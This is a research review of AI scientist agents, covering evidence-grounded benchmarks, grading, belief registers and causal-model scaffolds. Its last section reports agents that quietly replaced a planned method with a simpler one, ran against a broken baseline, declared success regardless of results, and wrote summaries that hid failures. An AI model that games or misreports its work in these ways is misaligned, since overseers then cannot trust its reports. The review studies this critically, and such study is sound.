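| Reversed | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell | PAX7 | PAX7 in 5, PECAM1 in 11 |

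Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that PECAM1 was missing from the withdrawn version but chose it anyway as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave the answer full marks.

Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent meets three conditions:

- It answers correctly on the original data.
- On the withdrawn data, it changes its answer or reports that the data can't support one.
- On the reversed data, it gives the answer that the data now support.

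Ordinary accuracy on this question was 100%. Only the three runs by Claude Haiku 4.5 met all three conditions, so evidence-grounded accuracy was 3/16, or 19%.

### Results on 18 questions

The main test used 18 questions about single-cell data from BAISBench, a biology benchmark. Zhang and Li chose them because each could be answered with a simple statistic computed from the data.

| Model | Right with data | Right without data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
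|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% |
| Average of the Claude models | 95% | 83% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 35% |

The Claude models got 83% of these questions right without any data, so the questions were a poor test of data analysis. It makes little difference here whether the models had seen the questions in training or knew the biology.

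The gap between 95% and 41% is too large to be random variation, since shuffling the data changed answers no more often than running the agent again did. The ranking of the models is much less certain. With 18 questions, the 95% interval for how often Opus followed reversed evidence runs from 39% to 80%. Haiku also leads partly because, when the data was withdrawn, it switched answers without reporting that anything was missing. Under a stricter rule requiring that report, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

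A serious objection to the test is that the hamstring question asks which gene "was used", and editing a file doesn't change what the original researchers did. A good biologist who saw PAX7, a well-known marker of muscle stem cells, behaving like a blood-vessel gene might also suspect that someone had mixed up the labels. On another question, Sonnet correctly concluded that a column of data looked mislabelled, because Zhang and Li had moved the values, and it kept the textbook answer.

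They acknowledge that doubting a surprising measurement can be good practice. But most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed only 67% of the biologically ordinary reversals, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, compared with 61% overall. Reasonable suspicion therefore seems to explain a minority of the cases, so the 41% is probably somewhat too harsh. It would be fairer to credit an agent that reports the conflict, whichever option it then chooses.

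### Hiding the names of the genes

If agents can't analyse the data well, they might miss a reversal even when they want to follow the evidence. To test this, Zhang and Li replaced gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The results for the Claude models were:

| | Real names | Hidden names |
|---|---|---|
| Right without data | 87% | 27% |
| Right with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
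| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

With gene names hidden, the agents had little besides the data to rely on and were right 91% of the time, so they could clearly do the analysis. With real names, their prior knowledge often outweighed the analysis. The experiment doesn't show whether they relied too heavily on that knowledge or were sensibly cautious, since hiding the names also removes any reason to suspect a mislabelled gene. Hiding names is still an easy and effective fix for a benchmark of data analysis.

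Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, take a similar precaution in a benchmark of 300 tasks. They generate results from a known mechanism, remove vocabulary that might help a model recall the original paper, and ask an agent to explain the results. A separate language model, given only the explanation, predicts what will happen under new conditions, so the agent gets no credit for anything it found in the data but left out. The researchers report a substantial gap between the agents' explanations and the true mechanisms.

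An answer can also be wrong even though the evidence produced it. Zhang and Li asked Opus to estimate the difference between two groups in a synthetic genetics problem. Opus estimated 1.87, and when they swapped the groups, it estimated −1.87. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so Opus scored zero both times, the same as an agent that had ignored the swap.

### Changing how graders mark

A fixed answer key can reward the wrong behaviour. When runs on the reversed data were scored against the original key, a run that followed the evidence beat one that didn't in only about 11% of comparisons, counting ties as half. The figure was 12% with an AI judge that read the analysis but also had the key, and it rose to 83% when Zhang and Li told the judge that matching the key wasn't enough.

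A further test added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer". The Claude agents never chose it on the original data but chose it in 57% of runs on the withdrawn data, where credit for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. Some of the apparent failure to respond to missing evidence therefore came from forcing the agents to pick a gene. The extra option had much less effect when the evidence was reversed, because the reversed data do support an answer.

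### Making agents record what they believe

Better marking doesn't make the agent reason better. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), which shares authors with the Ríos-García study, describes a habit that agents lack. A trained scientist asks of any result, even a welcome one, what the evidence would look like if the hypothesis were wrong. A model may be able to answer that question but not ask it unprompted. If so, software that asks it every time could help.

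Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built software that makes an agent keep a register of its hypotheses. The agent gives each hypothesis a probability and can change it only by attaching evidence. It can mark a hypothesis as supported at 80% or above and as refuted at 20% or below. In one run, the agent investigated how metal atoms arrange themselves in a family of crystals. It gave a plausible textbook explanation a probability of 50%, tested the explanation, lowered the probability to 14%, and marked the explanation as refuted.

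An ordinary planning agent with the same model spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. This comparison is a little unfair because the ordinary agent had no register to update. Takahara and Mizoguchi also don't compare the accuracy of the two agents' conclusions. The agent with the register chooses its own probabilities and judges its own evidence, and every hypothesis it first rated above 70% ended up as supported. They point out that the agent may have judged well at the start or tested the hypotheses it favoured too gently.

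The register also depends on the model being capable enough to use it. In one of three runs, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached a result to any hypothesis. A person reading the register could at least see that the results were missing.

There is better evidence that software can improve the conclusions themselves. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, have an agent maintain several rival causal models, each with a diagram of what affects what and equations for the effects. The agent then repeats a cycle:

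1. It looks for an experiment on which the rival models disagree most.
2. It records each model's prediction before running the experiment.
3. It revises the models whose predictions failed.
4. It discards any revision that conflicts with earlier results.

On DiscoverPhysics, the test with simulated worlds, this raised GPT-5.5's success rate on a single attempt from 7% to 56% and GPT-5.4's from 2% to 38%. Both models also used fewer experiments. With four other scaffolds, GPT-5.5's success rate was between 7% and 11%, so adding just any scaffold wasn't enough.

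This is strong evidence against the claim that scaffolds can't repair poor scientific reasoning. Ríos-García and colleagues had tested that claim by starting agents off with steps from earlier successful runs. In tasks that require inquiry, this helped only when the agents received nearly the whole solution. But unlike EvoSCM, a partial solution doesn't make agents compare rival predictions. The models and tasks also differed, so newer models may be better able to use the help.

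### When the experiment isn't the one in the plan

A register of beliefs is useful only if the agent ran the experiment it describes. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports four attempts to have AI agents take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper, three of which failed. The agents used Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and evaluation, and Claude models for coding and writing.

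One project was meant to combine a learned model of an environment with a particular planning method. When training hit time limits with 1% of the steps complete, the coding agent replaced the planning method with a simpler, more familiar one. Any result would then have been evidence about the simpler method rather than the original one. Trehan and Chopra saw this kind of drift repeatedly. Agents also ran comparisons against a baseline system performing 95% below its published level, which made the comparisons meaningless.

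The agents tended to declare success regardless of the results. The agents evaluating the experiments relied on summaries written by other agents, which emphasised good news and ignored obvious failures. Trehan and Chopra suspect that training models to please users encourages this, but they didn't test it.

The fourth project produced a paper on why a method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety rules can fail. A conference that required AI first authors accepted 48 of 254 submissions, including this one. The paper passed a code audit, and one of the three AI reviewers found no significant weaknesses. But during the project, the agents failed to flag faulty output until a person stepped in, and people also toned down the paper's claims. Its acceptance is therefore evidence of what the agents can do with human help.

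Trehan and Chopra didn't measure how often these failures occur, and four projects with models from 2025 can't show it. Their advice to evaluate an agent's experiment from the raw data and logs, rather than from the agent's account of them, is still sensible.
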